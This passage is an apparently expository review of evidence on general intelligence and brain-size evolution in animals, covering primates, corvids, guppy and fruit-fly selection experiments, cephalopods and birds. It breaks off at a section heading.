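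Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation between the birds as possible. Since the three correlations are equal, each test gets the same weight. When *k* tests all correlate at *r*, this sum accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation, which here is (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 67%. Each test's correlation with the sum, called its loading, is about 0.82.

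The formula also shows that a general factor is easy to find. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers usually look for a factor on which every test loads positively and which explains more than 30% of the variation. Even three unrelated tests would pass the 30% threshold, with 33%. Five tests that correlate at only 0.2 would meet both criteria, with 36%, although birds' scores on one test would explain just 4% of the variation in their scores on another.

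A factor describes a group of animals. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a factor doesn't measure how general any one animal's abilities are. Without crows 4 and 5, the memory and detour scores of the other three run in exactly opposite directions, and the general factor disappears.

### Individuals and species

The rows of such a table can be individuals of one species or whole species. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) uses *g* for a factor between individuals and *G* for a factor between species. The two could have different causes. A healthy, calm crow may do better than a sick, nervous one on every test, but that doesn't explain why crows do better than pigeons. Species may differ in several separate abilities that evolved together, just as large mammals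 have both bigger hearts and longer legs than small ones, though hearts and legs are separate organs.

Whether clever species gain power depends more directly on *G* than on *g*. But *g* can help show whether a single ability underlies *G*, because separate abilities that evolved together need not vary together among members of the same species.

### Comparisons between primates

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) searched decades of laboratory studies for tests on which some primates had done better than others. They found nine kinds of test, including detours, tool use and memory for hidden food. The tests covered 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques). Because small changes in procedure can alter scores, they combined studies only if the procedures were nearly identical, which left them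 with 30 separate rankings.

Their statistical model gave each genus one overall score and could add a bonus or penalty for any kind of test at which it was unusually good or bad. The overall scores alone correctly predicted which of two genera did better in 194 of 229 comparisons, or 85%. Adding the bonuses and penalties did not improve the predictions. Great apes did better than every other group.

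Large gaps in the data make the lack of specialists less striking. Many genera appeared in only one or two of the 30 rankings, too few to reveal a special talent, and none of the tests involved social problems. Deaner and colleagues also accept that the best genera might have several distinct abilities that evolved together.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used behaviour in the field instead. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and took counts of deception from an earlier survey. They then corrected for how much each species had been studied. Across 62 species, all five measures were positively correlated with one another, at 0.51 to 0.74, and one component accounted for 65% of the variation. It still accounted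 for 53% after they corrected for similarities between closely related species.

Counts like these may reflect what observers expect to see. Chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins made up 96% of the tool-use cases in an earlier collection that *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes, and scientists may be quicker to see cleverness in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. But Reader and colleagues got much the same result when they left out the great apes. Their scores also correlated at 0.6 with Deaner and colleagues' laboratory scores. Observer bias in the counts and a laboratory test that suits apes' hands are different problems, so the agreement between the two studies is better evidence than either study alone.

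Reader and colleagues infer that high general intelligence evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Baboons and macaques are close relatives, and counting them separately depends on a reconstruction that assumes as few evolutionary changes as possible. Capuchins are a stronger case of separate evolution because they are monkeys of the Americas and many of their relatives are less inventive.

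A general factor among other primates may not extend to humans. Pika and colleagues gave ravens the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Their paper, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, describes an earlier study in which Esther Herrmann's team gave the battery to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, but far better than either ape species on social ones. Herrmann's team concluded that the difference between humans and apes is not simply one of general intelligence.

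### One test for 36 species

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014) compared species more directly by giving the same two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species, mostly mammals. In the "A-not-B" task, an animal learns to find food in one place, watches the experimenter move it to another, and then has to resist searching in the old place. In the cylinder task, it learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal has to go around to the end without bumping into the side. Absolute brain size best predicted a species' score, while social group size predicted little.

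That result has not held up well outside monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a reanalysis, reports that monkeys and apes were the only animals to beat chance on the A-not-B task, and the only group in which scores rose with brain size. But the task also requires an animal to follow a human hand. In 2016 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues trained New Caledonian crows to track food moved by a person, and these crows became more likely to pass than crows with unrelated training. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that all three birds matched great apes on the cylinder task, even though great apes' brains are many times larger. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that larger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained ones, so absolute brain size may be a useful guide within a group but a poor one between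 groups.

These tasks may also have little to do with self-control in general. Parrots do poorly on the cylinder task, although they are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward. This contrast prompted the question in one paper's title, *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* Two tasks that both involve holding back a movement can't settle whether intelligence is general.

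### Differences within a species

Deaner and colleagues suggested checking whether the same individuals do well on every task, and many researchers have since tried. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that animal studies have found general factors explaining 30% to 60% of the variation, compared with about 40% in humans. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, found a general factor in pigeons. But *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* found only weak correlations among four abilities in pheasants, some of them negative. The main component explained 35% of the variation, compared with the 25% expected from four unrelated tests.

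In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between different abilities. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. By the formula above, five tests that all correlated at 0.185 would yield a factor explaining 35% of the variation. Some of the factors found in earlier studies may therefore reflect only weak correlations between abilities.

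On the other hand, the tests are unreliable. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a review of 44 studies on 25 species, found average repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28, where 1 would mean that an animal always gets the same score relative to others. Two tests that noisy can hardly correlate above 0.3 even if they measure the same ability, so the true correlation might be much higher than 0.185. It might also be lower, since hunger or fear can affect an animal's scores on every test and so raise the measured correlation. Averaging over many animals removes much of this noise, which may be one reason correlations between species are so much higher.

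Burkart and colleagues think general intelligence exists in rodents and primates, but they want researchers who find a statistical factor to show also that it is related to reasoning and flexible behaviour. By their account, rodent researchers increasingly show this, while primate and bird researchers rarely test for it. They describe the animal mind as a mixture of inborn modules and learned skills, which an animal acquires through general ability and then performs automatically, much as people learn to drive. A skill that looks specialised may therefore have come from general learning.

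Some of their critics replied that *g* and *G* have different origins. For example, *g* might come from differences in how many harmful mutations individuals carry, and *G* from differences in brain structure between species. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues answer that estimates of *g* and *G* correlate at 0.918, but only on tests where scores vary widely. This restriction is reasonable, since a test that every animal passes can't reveal differences. But it also leaves out much of the evidence, so I would not put much weight on such a high figure.

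### Barton and Barrett's objection

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the idea of measuring how intelligent different species are. Comparative psychologists usually picture thinking as a separate process that works on information from the senses and then directs the muscles. On this view, the same thinking could in principle take place in an ape or an octopus, and the differences between their bodies would only make experiments harder.

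Barton and Barrett reply that brains contain no such division. In primates, connections that carry visual information run through much of the cortex, including areas that also handle attention, working memory and number. A macaque's primary visual area, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, is 51% as large as a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% as large. Barton and Barrett doubt anyone can say which of these areas are for seeing and which are for thinking. For the same reason, they think it is a mistake to measure intelligence by brain size. Brains may grow for many reasons, including better vision and finer control of movement.

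They also cite experiments in which the body affected what an animal or a child seemed to understand. When researchers performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey, the monkeys' expectations depended on whether their own thumbs could make the movement the trick required. Human infants who fail the A-not-B task may pass it if an experimenter attaches weights to their arms or stands them up. If the task measured only whether an infant had a concept of a hidden object, these changes shouldn't matter.

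A second complaint is that researchers look for human traits in other animals. Planning, reasoning and self-control became the standard topics because psychologists had studied them in people and computer scientists had tried to reproduce them in machines. Biologists call some cognition "higher", a term they don't apply to locomotion. They also call crows "feathered apes" but don't describe apes by comparing them to crows. Barton and Barrett add that whatever makes humans unusual need not be what distinguishes other species from each other.

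They therefore think biologists overstate convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates both solve problems, but similar behaviour can come from very different processes. An octopus has a soft body that can bend almost anywhere, and its arms control themselves so much that a severed arm keeps exploring. Biologists have also proposed that brain size in vertebrates is related to how social and long-lived they are, but in cephalopods it is unrelated to either.

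The experiments with weights and thumbs are the most persuasive part of this argument, but a defender of general intelligence can accept them. A sore hand can lower a person's score on a written exam without changing what they know. The complaint about human traits is a fair warning about how people choose tests. We should be a little suspicious when our closest relatives come top on tests that humans designed, but this bias doesn't explain as easily why crows and parrots also do well on many of the same tests.

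### Tasks that animals never meet in the wild

The best argument against the idea that animals have only specialised skills is that some of them solve problems evolution can't have prepared them for. Rooks apparently don't use tools in the wild but do in captivity, which Reader and colleagues take as a sign of general ability. Balakhonov and Rose tested two carrion crows on remembering coloured squares on a screen, which wild crows never have to do, and the birds held about as many in mind as monkeys did. Balakhonov and Rose also mention that members of the crow family can learn to judge whether two things are the same or different, and outperformed monkeys on an identical version of the task.

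The psychologist Duane Rumbaugh devised a test that deals more directly with differences in eyesight and dexterity. An animal learned which of two objects earned a reward, and the experimenter then switched the reward to the other object. Rumbaugh compared how well animals adjusted when they had learned the first choice to 67% accuracy and when they had learned it to 84%. More learning should make switching harder for an animal that had merely formed a habit, but easier for one that had grasped the rule "if this stops working, try the other". Deaner and colleagues report that chimpanzees and gorillas scored best of eleven genera, and that two kinds of small lemur and the talapoin, a small monkey, scored worst. Because the test compares each animal's performance with its own earlier performance, poor eyesight or clumsy hands can't easily explain the result.

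These findings are strong evidence against the idea that the mind is made only of narrow modules. They are weaker evidence against Barton and Barrett's view, which doesn't deny that animals can be flexible. Crows and monkeys both have excellent colour vision, and both can pick out a square on a screen. Deaner and colleagues concede that they may have measured only general ability with visual problems. To answer Barton and Barrett fully, researchers would need to find the same ability in animals that rely on different senses, for example by testing lemurs with smells.

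### What can still be compared

If Barton and Barrett are right, nobody can rank crows, dolphins and octopuses by intelligence, and similar test scores don't show that their minds work alike. We can still compare what animals do. Barton and Barrett accept that distantly related species can all behave intelligently, and that many of them face the same general problem of putting together a long series of actions to get a reward. They also recommend comparing close relatives with similar bodies. Biologists have done this with *Heliconius* butterflies to connect vision, memory and foraging.

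Biologists can also count how often a species invents new ways of feeding, then see whether inventive species survive longer or spread further than their relatives, without needing a theory of how the animals think. Comparisons based on brain size are harder to interpret. If large-brained birds survive better than small-brained ones, something about a large brain probably helps, but it could be sharper vision, finer control of the beak, or a greater ability to solve new problems.

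## When is a bigger brain worth its cost?

A bigger brain is worth having when what an animal learns brings it more food, safety or offspring than it gives up to grow and run the brain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and animals with larger brains tend to grow more slowly and have fewer young. The benefits that make up for this seem to vary from group to group. Large brains are associated with a diet of fruit in primates, social life in whales and dolphins, life on the seafloor in octopuses and their relatives, and hard winters in some birds.

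### The energy a brain uses

Most mammals spend 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Monkeys and apes spend about 8%. Adult humans spend 20–25%, although the brain is only 2% of their weight. The share is 44% in a five-year-old child and about 87% in a newborn. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* gives a range of 2–10% for vertebrates other than humans.

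Energy use rises faster with size in brains than in bodies. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* estimates that a mammal's brain 100 times larger needs about 50 times as much energy, while a body 100 times larger needs about 31 times as much.

The brain also needs a steady supply of energy. A hungry animal can stop growing or put off breeding, but it can't safely cut the supply to its brain. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* notes that interruptions generally do lasting damage. An animal therefore has to be able to feed its brain through the worst part of the year, however plentiful food is in the rest.

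Evidence that larger-brained animals use more energy overall is mixed. *The effects of laboratory housing and spatial enrichment on brain size* found no link between brain size and resting energy use in wild-caught mosquitofish. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* calls the evidence for such a link within mammals or birds limited.

Some animals seem to fuel a larger brain by using less energy elsewhere. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found that among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains had smaller guts. They also laid larger eggs and put more effort into caring for their young, so each offspring required more from its parents.

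### Guppies bred for larger brains

Species differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what a larger brain does by itself. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues therefore bred guppies for brain size. They could measure a brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair breed before killing the parents. They founded one line from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and another from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. They did this in three separate populations. After two generations the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, and later by as much as 15%.

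In results first reported in 2013, large-brained females did better at learning to tell two symbols from four. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and about 19% fewer young in their first brood. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the number test showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013).

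Further tests gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males learned more quickly how to get through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no such advantage among 96 females in a test that repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward. The larger brains probably helped with some kinds of learning but not others.

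Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, tested whether larger brains help guppies stay alive. They put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams, half with large brains and half with small ones. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Among males there was no real difference, with 38% of the large-brained and 40% of the small-brained fish surviving. Large-brained males are more colourful, and the researchers suspect that this made them easier for the predator to spot.

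Without predators, however, the small-brained fish from the same lines outlived the large-brained ones. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept guppies in individual tanks with plenty of food until they died. The small-brained fish lived 1,274 days on average, 22% longer than the large-brained fish, which lived 1,044. Earlier work had found that large-brained fish had weaker innate immunity, the body's first defence against infection. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* found that large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, although they ate as readily and digested their food as well as small-brained females.

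Whether a larger brain is good for a guppy therefore depends on what is likely to kill it. About half the fish in the streams were dead within thirteen weeks of the predator's arrival, so few would have lived long enough for faster ageing to matter. Smaller broods, however, are a disadvantage from the start. The researchers counted survivors but not offspring, so we don't know whether the large-brained females left more offspring than the small-brained ones.

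Guppies may also be a poor guide to other animals. In 1995 the anthropologist Leslie Aiello and her colleague Peter Wheeler proposed that humans' ancestors could support larger brains because their guts shrank. The guppies' smaller guts seem to support this idea, but Aiello told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". She wanted to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

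### Fruit flies and wasps bred for better learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to learn better. They offered flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both flavours without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter left more descendants, and within about twenty generations the populations learned much better than ordinary flies.

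In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that the larvae of these flies did worse than ordinary larvae when they had to compete for scarce food. Good learners had this disadvantage whether or not they ever learned anything. In later experiments, they also lived shorter lives. The trade-off also works in reverse. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that had adapted to poor food over many generations had become worse at learning.

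Better learning can have smaller drawbacks than this, however. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that learned associations much faster after ten generations of selective breeding. Their brains were no larger than those of ordinary wasps, and tests of their lifespan, fat reserves and number of eggs showed only modest drawbacks. Learning and brain size can evidently evolve separately, so greater intelligence does not always bring the drawbacks of a larger brain.

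### When the benefit comes late

Animals usually have to grow and fuel a brain before they benefit from it. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much the delay can matter.

An animal breeds once a year at a constant rate, starting in its first year. A bigger brain cuts that rate by 10%, and what the animal learns lowers its yearly risk of death only from its fourth year. Let *s* be its normal chance of surviving a year and *m* its yearly risk of death from the fourth year on. The number of breeding seasons it can expect is then

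1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³/*m*

The first three terms are its chances of being alive to breed in each of the first three years. The last is its chance of reaching the fourth year, *s*³, multiplied by the 1/*m* seasons it can then expect. An animal that produces only 90% as many young each season needs about 1.11 times as many seasons (1/0.9) to break even.

| | Survival 90% a year | Survival 50% a year |
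| --- | --- | --- |
| Seasons expected with the smaller brain | 10 | 2 |
| Seasons needed with the bigger brain | 11.11 | 2.22 |
| Seasons in the first three years | 2.71 | 1.75 |
| Seasons needed from the fourth year on | 8.40 | 0.47 |
| Normal yearly risk of death | 10% | 50% |
| Risk needed from the fourth year on | 8.7% | 26.5% |
| Fall in risk needed | 13% | 47% |

The animal with 90% survival has to cut its later risk by only about 13%. The animal with 50% survival has to cut its later risk by about 47%, because it has only a one-in-eight chance of living long enough to use what it has learned.

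A large brain can still be worthwhile for a short-lived animal, but the animal has to learn fast. If learning lowered the risk of death from the first year, a 10% reduction would be enough at any rate of survival. If it did so only from the second year, the animal with 50% survival would need an 18% reduction.

### Which vertebrates can afford large brains

The benefits of a larger brain can't explain all the differences in brain size between groups of vertebrates, though biologists have traditionally relied on them, as *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) points out. For its body size, the average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a cold-blooded vertebrate. Even birds and mammals with simple diets and social lives have larger brains than fishes whose diets and social lives are complex.

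Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) examined the energy demands of growing a brain in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*. A young animal has to grow quickly to escape the dangers of being small, and its brain and body compete for energy. Parents can ease this conflict by producing larger young, which have less growing left to do. Across up to 2,580 species, larger newborns were associated with larger adult brains in mammals, birds and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), many of which nourish their embryos. The researchers found no such link in animals that abandon their eggs.

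Body temperature also matters, because when an animal cools, its brain's energy use falls much less than its body's. A cold animal therefore spends a larger share of its energy on its brain. Song and colleagues found that warm bodies and large newborns were each associated with larger brains, and that their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. In birds and mammals, resting energy use had no direct effect on brain size once they accounted for temperature and newborn size.

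These results help explain why apes, dolphins, crows and parrots could all evolve large brains. All of them are warm-blooded, and their parents feed them while their brains are growing. But most mammals and birds meet these conditions without being especially clever, so the conditions only make a large brain possible, and something else has to make it worthwhile.

### Diet in primates

For decades the leading explanation was the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains to keep track of allies and rivals. Species that live in larger groups do tend to have larger brains. But in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted relative brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. *Questioning common claims about human brain evolution* (Bownds, 2022) summarises a later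 review in which DeCasien and colleagues again concluded that ecology was the better predictor.

Eating fruit could favour large brains because fruit is hard to find. A monkey has to remember where scattered trees are and when they ripen, while leaves are nearly everywhere. But fruit also contains more usable energy than leaves and can be digested with a smaller gut, so fruit-eaters may have larger brains simply because they have enough energy to support them. The comparison between species doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

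The evidence against social life as a cause of brain growth isn't conclusive either. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) still describes much uncertainty about what drove brain growth in mammals. Group size is also a crude measure of social demands, since a monkey in a small group with shifting alliances may have more to keep track of than an antelope in a large herd.

### Social life in whales and dolphins

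The best support for a social explanation comes from whales and dolphins. In 2017 Kieran Fox, Michael Muthukrishna and Susanne Shultz compared brain size and behaviour across about 90 species. Species in medium-sized groups had the largest brains and the widest range of social behaviour. Species that lived in small, loose groups or gathered in very large schools had smaller brains. This pattern makes some sense if relationships matter more than group size, because an animal can hardly know every member of a school of thousands.

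In a review of the book *Beautiful Minds*, Marino (2008) argues that social life drove brain growth in both dolphins and primates. She reasons that the two groups live in such different surroundings that their social lives are the most likely cause of their similar minds. This argument is weaker if diet explains primate brains better than social life does. Dolphins that live in groups may also find or catch food together, so it is hard to separate the social benefits from those of better hunting. Researchers also know much less about the daily lives of most whales than about those of monkeys.

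Elsewhere the evidence for a social explanation is uneven. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of carnivores in which the link between social life and brain size came only from the dog family. In African mole-rats and in reptiles, solitary species had the larger brains. But the paper also cites an analysis of many earlier studies, mostly of mammals and birds, that found a positive relationship overall between social life and mental ability. Social life probably favours larger brains in some lineages, but it isn't a general requirement.

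### Octopuses and other cephalopods

Octopuses are the hardest case for a social explanation of large brains. A common octopus lives for a year or two, mostly alone. Its mother stops eating to guard her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, so the young octopus can't learn from her. Many cephalopods also eat members of their own species, which makes it dangerous for them to learn from one another.

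Basava and colleagues tested a mathematical model that includes both social and solitary learners. It assumes that larger brains are a greater burden but hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive or breed. Whether animals learn from others or by trial and error, the more this knowledge helps them, the larger the brains they evolve. The model predicts that solitary learners will evolve larger brains where food is plentiful but takes skill to get, and that they will benefit little or not at all from living in groups.

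To check these predictions, the researchers searched 3,933 papers for data on the 79 cephalopod species whose adult brains had been measured in comparable ways. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body size than open-water species, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). A standard deviation here measures how much brain size varies across all the species. Species in shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Species that live in groups tended to have smaller ones, but the true effect could be zero.

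The social result was similar when the researchers looked only at squid and cuttlefish, so octopuses alone didn't produce it. But the prediction about social life was easy to satisfy, since the model allowed a weak link, no link or a negative one. The researchers also assumed that shallow water and the seafloor offer richer and more complicated conditions than the deep sea and open water, but didn't measure how much skill it takes to find food on the seafloor. These habitats differ in many other ways, including light and the number of hiding places, and any of these differences might favour a larger brain.

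#### Why die so young?

A habitat that rewards learning doesn't explain why animals as clever as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish live so briefly. In 2019 Piero Amodio and colleagues proposed that these animals became both clever and short-lived because their ancestors lost their outer shells. The shells had protected them but made it harder to move. Without them, the animals could hunt in more places but were easier for fish and other predators to eat. Those that could hide, deceive a predator or find new food were more likely to survive. Natural selection also favoured growing fast and breeding early, because an animal that will probably be eaten soon gains little from a body built to last.

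Nautiluses, which are distant relatives of octopuses, fit this proposal. They have kept their outer shells, have simpler brains and can live for 20 years or more. But this is only one comparison, because the ancestors of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish seem to have lost their outer shell just once. Losing a shell may encourage the evolution of intelligence, but it doesn't guarantee it, since many sea slugs have also lost their shells and rely largely on chemical defences.

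Octopuses die early because of how they breed, not simply because running a large brain damages them. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, which control breeding, from female octopuses that were guarding eggs. They abandoned the eggs, began eating again and lived much longer.

Breeding only once may even make learning more valuable. The animal in the earlier illustration had young every year, so by dying early it lost only part of its breeding life, whereas an octopus that dies before it breeds leaves no young. Suppose that one in ten young octopuses survives from settling on the seafloor to breeding, and that a bigger brain means each breeder lays 10% fewer eggs. To make up for the lost eggs, 11.1% have to survive. If learning helps throughout that time, it only has to lower the risk of death at each moment by about 5%, because small reductions in risk add up. These numbers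 are invented too, but they show how a large brain can be worth having in a short life if learning starts early.

### Two ways to survive a hard winter

Birds provide the best test of the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the proposal that large brains evolve because flexible behaviour protects animals from new or changing conditions. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues estimated brain sizes in 1,217 species by filling 4,744 museum skulls with lead shot (*Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, 2016). They used fifteen years of satellite images to measure how much plant growth changed within each species' range.

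Among birds that stay in one region all year, species in more variable places had larger brains for their body size. This held both in places with snowy winters and in warmer places where conditions changed from year to year. The pattern remained after accounting for diet, habitat and three measures of social life.

However, variable conditions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in brain size. Much of the rest comes from body size. Conditions therefore explain a larger share of the variation that body size doesn't explain, but much of that variation could still have other causes. The figure differed greatly between groups, reaching 19% in woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% in owls.

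Birds may have evolved larger brains after moving into variable regions, or only large-brained birds may have managed to settle there. Sayol and colleagues reconstructed how brain size evolved and found more support for the first explanation, but they can't rule out the second. Both explanations fit the idea that flexible behaviour helps in such places. Testing whether large brains help species to spread requires other kinds of evidence.

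Migrating birds had smaller brains than birds that stayed, and the further they travelled, the smaller their brains were. They may need less flexibility because they avoid the worst season by leaving, or they may have less energy for a brain because flying uses so much.

Some birds stay through the winter and survive with small brains. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, compared 1,280 species that don't migrate. In most parts of the world, medium-sized brains were the most common. In regions with harsh, unpredictable winters, large-brained and small-brained species were both more common than expected by chance, and there were almost none in between.

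Grouse are the clearest example of the small-brained strategy. They can live on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter but hard to digest. In the harshest regions, small-brained birds generally had large bodies, which hold heat and fat well, and many young, so their numbers could recover after a bad year. Large-brained birds ate richer food and raised fewer young. Some hide food in autumn or change how they forage when the snow comes.

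Fristoe and Botero think the strategies are hard to combine because a large gut and a large brain both use so much energy. Medium-sized brains are nearly absent, which suggests that a bird gains little from having one. More species in these regions had large brains than small ones, so the cognitive buffer hypothesis describes the more common solution. But a grouse survives the same winter without a large brain, by needing less from its surroundings.

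### Lineages whose brains shrank

Brains have shrunk in some animals, which should be rare if more intelligence is nearly always worth having. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* notes that newts and salamanders have reduced brains. In 2005 Kamran Safi and colleagues reconstructed the history of brain size in bats and found that brains had grown in bats that manoeuvre among obstacles and shrunk in fast fliers.

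*Myotragus*, a small, extinct relative of goats that lived on Majorca, had a brain about half the size expected for its body. It evolved on an island with little food to spare and no large predators. Such an animal gains less from noticing danger and more from saving energy.

A smaller brain does not necessarily mean less intelligence, since bats that fly among branches may need extra brain tissue just to steer and interpret echoes. But natural selection has clearly not pushed brain size in one direction. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) describes the evidence for a worldwide trend towards greater intelligence as weak.

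Arold also gives a reason to doubt that energy is the main obstacle. A cleverer animal can find richer food, process it with tools or hunt with others, so a large brain might bring in enough extra energy to cover what it uses. This is plausible for an animal with suitable food within reach and a body that can exploit it, but less so for a grouse in a snow-covered forest or a goat on an island with little to eat.

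This evidence better fits the view that intelligence is a specialisation than the view that it is worth having almost everywhere. Large brains evolved mainly where animals had enough energy to support them and could learn something useful early enough to benefit from it, while other animals in the same habitats did well without them. Intelligence is a broader specialisation than echolocation, though, since it has benefited fruit-eating monkeys, group-living dolphins, solitary octopuses and birds in snowy habitats.

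A defender of the more general view could reply that greater intelligence would be useful to nearly every animal, but that for most its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Brain sizes can't refute this, because they reflect the benefits of intelligence minus its drawbacks. The guppies that had fewer young and the fly larvae that competed poorly for scarce food show only that the drawbacks are real.

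## Do big-brained species survive and spread better than others?

Big-brained species do survive and spread better on average, but the advantage is modest and some groups of animals don't show it. Birds with large brains for their body size live longer than other birds, and large-brained birds and mammals have more often settled successfully where people released them. Large-brained mammals were also more likely to survive the extinctions that accompanied the last ice age, but many are now in greater danger than their relatives because they breed slowly.

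### What the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts

The cognitive buffer hypothesis is that large brains protect animals from new or changing conditions. If it is right, large-brained species should have lower death rates and longer lives. Their populations should vary less in size from year to year and be more likely to last after arriving somewhere new. These species should also be less likely to die out when their surroundings change.

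One of these predictions can hold while another fails, because population size depends on births as well as deaths. A large-brained species may lose fewer adults each year than its relatives and still decline if it has too few young to replace them.

### Survival and lifespan

Willow ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, weigh about the same as cockatoos, but their brains are only a quarter to a third as heavy. Harvard Gazette's *big brains better for birds* (2007) describes how Daniel Sol, Tamás Székely and two colleagues tested whether such differences affect survival. They collected brain sizes, body weights and death rates for 224 bird species from polar, temperate and tropical regions. Species with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates in the wild.

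Studies of lifespan also suggest that big-brained species survive better. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, compared the greatest recorded ages of 384 species. They adjusted for how many birds people had followed and whether the birds lived in captivity, since both affect the records, and for body weight, latitude, clutch size and incubation time. Larger-brained species still lived longer, though the relationship was fairly weak. Silva (2020), in *A synergistic approach explains the evolutionary connection between brain size and longevity*, summarises another analysis of birds that found a direct link between brain size and lifespan, but calls the direct evidence for the cognitive buffer hypothesis poor.

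But large brains and long lives could go together for other reasons. A large brain needs slow growth and extra parental care, which may slow the whole life cycle and lengthen life as a by-product. Biologists call this the expensive brain hypothesis. Or long-lived animals may evolve large brains because they have more time to use what they learn.

Smeele, Conde and colleagues (2022), in *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots*, tried to separate the cognitive buffer from the expensive brain using zoo records of 133,818 parrots. For each species they fitted a curve for the risk of death at age *x*:

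exp(*a*₀ − *a*₁*x*) + *c* + exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*)

The first term is the risk to young birds, which falls with age. The second is a constant risk, and the third is the risk from ageing, which rises. They used these curves to work out life expectancy at birth for 217 species. It ranged from under two years in one small fig parrot to over 35 in the scarlet macaw.

The link between large brains and long life hardly changed when the model included development time and clutch size, which suggests that large brains don't lengthen life only by slowing development. At the same body weight, a brain one standard deviation larger went with a life expectancy 0.22 standard deviations longer (on a logarithmic scale) without these factors and 0.18 with them. The figure was 0.16 in a smaller set of species for which the age at first breeding was also known.

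Smeele and colleagues tested whether large brains protect animals from danger by measuring ageing in zoo parrots, which don't starve or meet predators. If clever parrots in the wild died less often from accidents, hunger and predators, natural selection would have favoured bodies that lasted longer, and their descendants would age slowly even in a cage. The result is small but consistent with this explanation. It also fits the idea that long life evolved before large brains, although Minias and Podlaszczuk found that in birds as a whole, most of the variety in brain size evolved before most of the variety in lifespan.

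Comparing individuals of one species avoids some of these problems. Kotrschal and colleagues did this with guppies and found that larger brains helped females, but not males, to survive a predator. Researchers in Finland studied 486 small birds over two winters to see which ones pygmy owls killed. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports that the victims' skulls were 2–7% smaller than those of other birds, but only when the risk from owls was high. This fits the idea that a larger brain helps a bird avoid predators. But hunger early in life can stunt the brain, so the small-headed birds may also have been weaker.

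### Why slow breeding need not cancel the benefit

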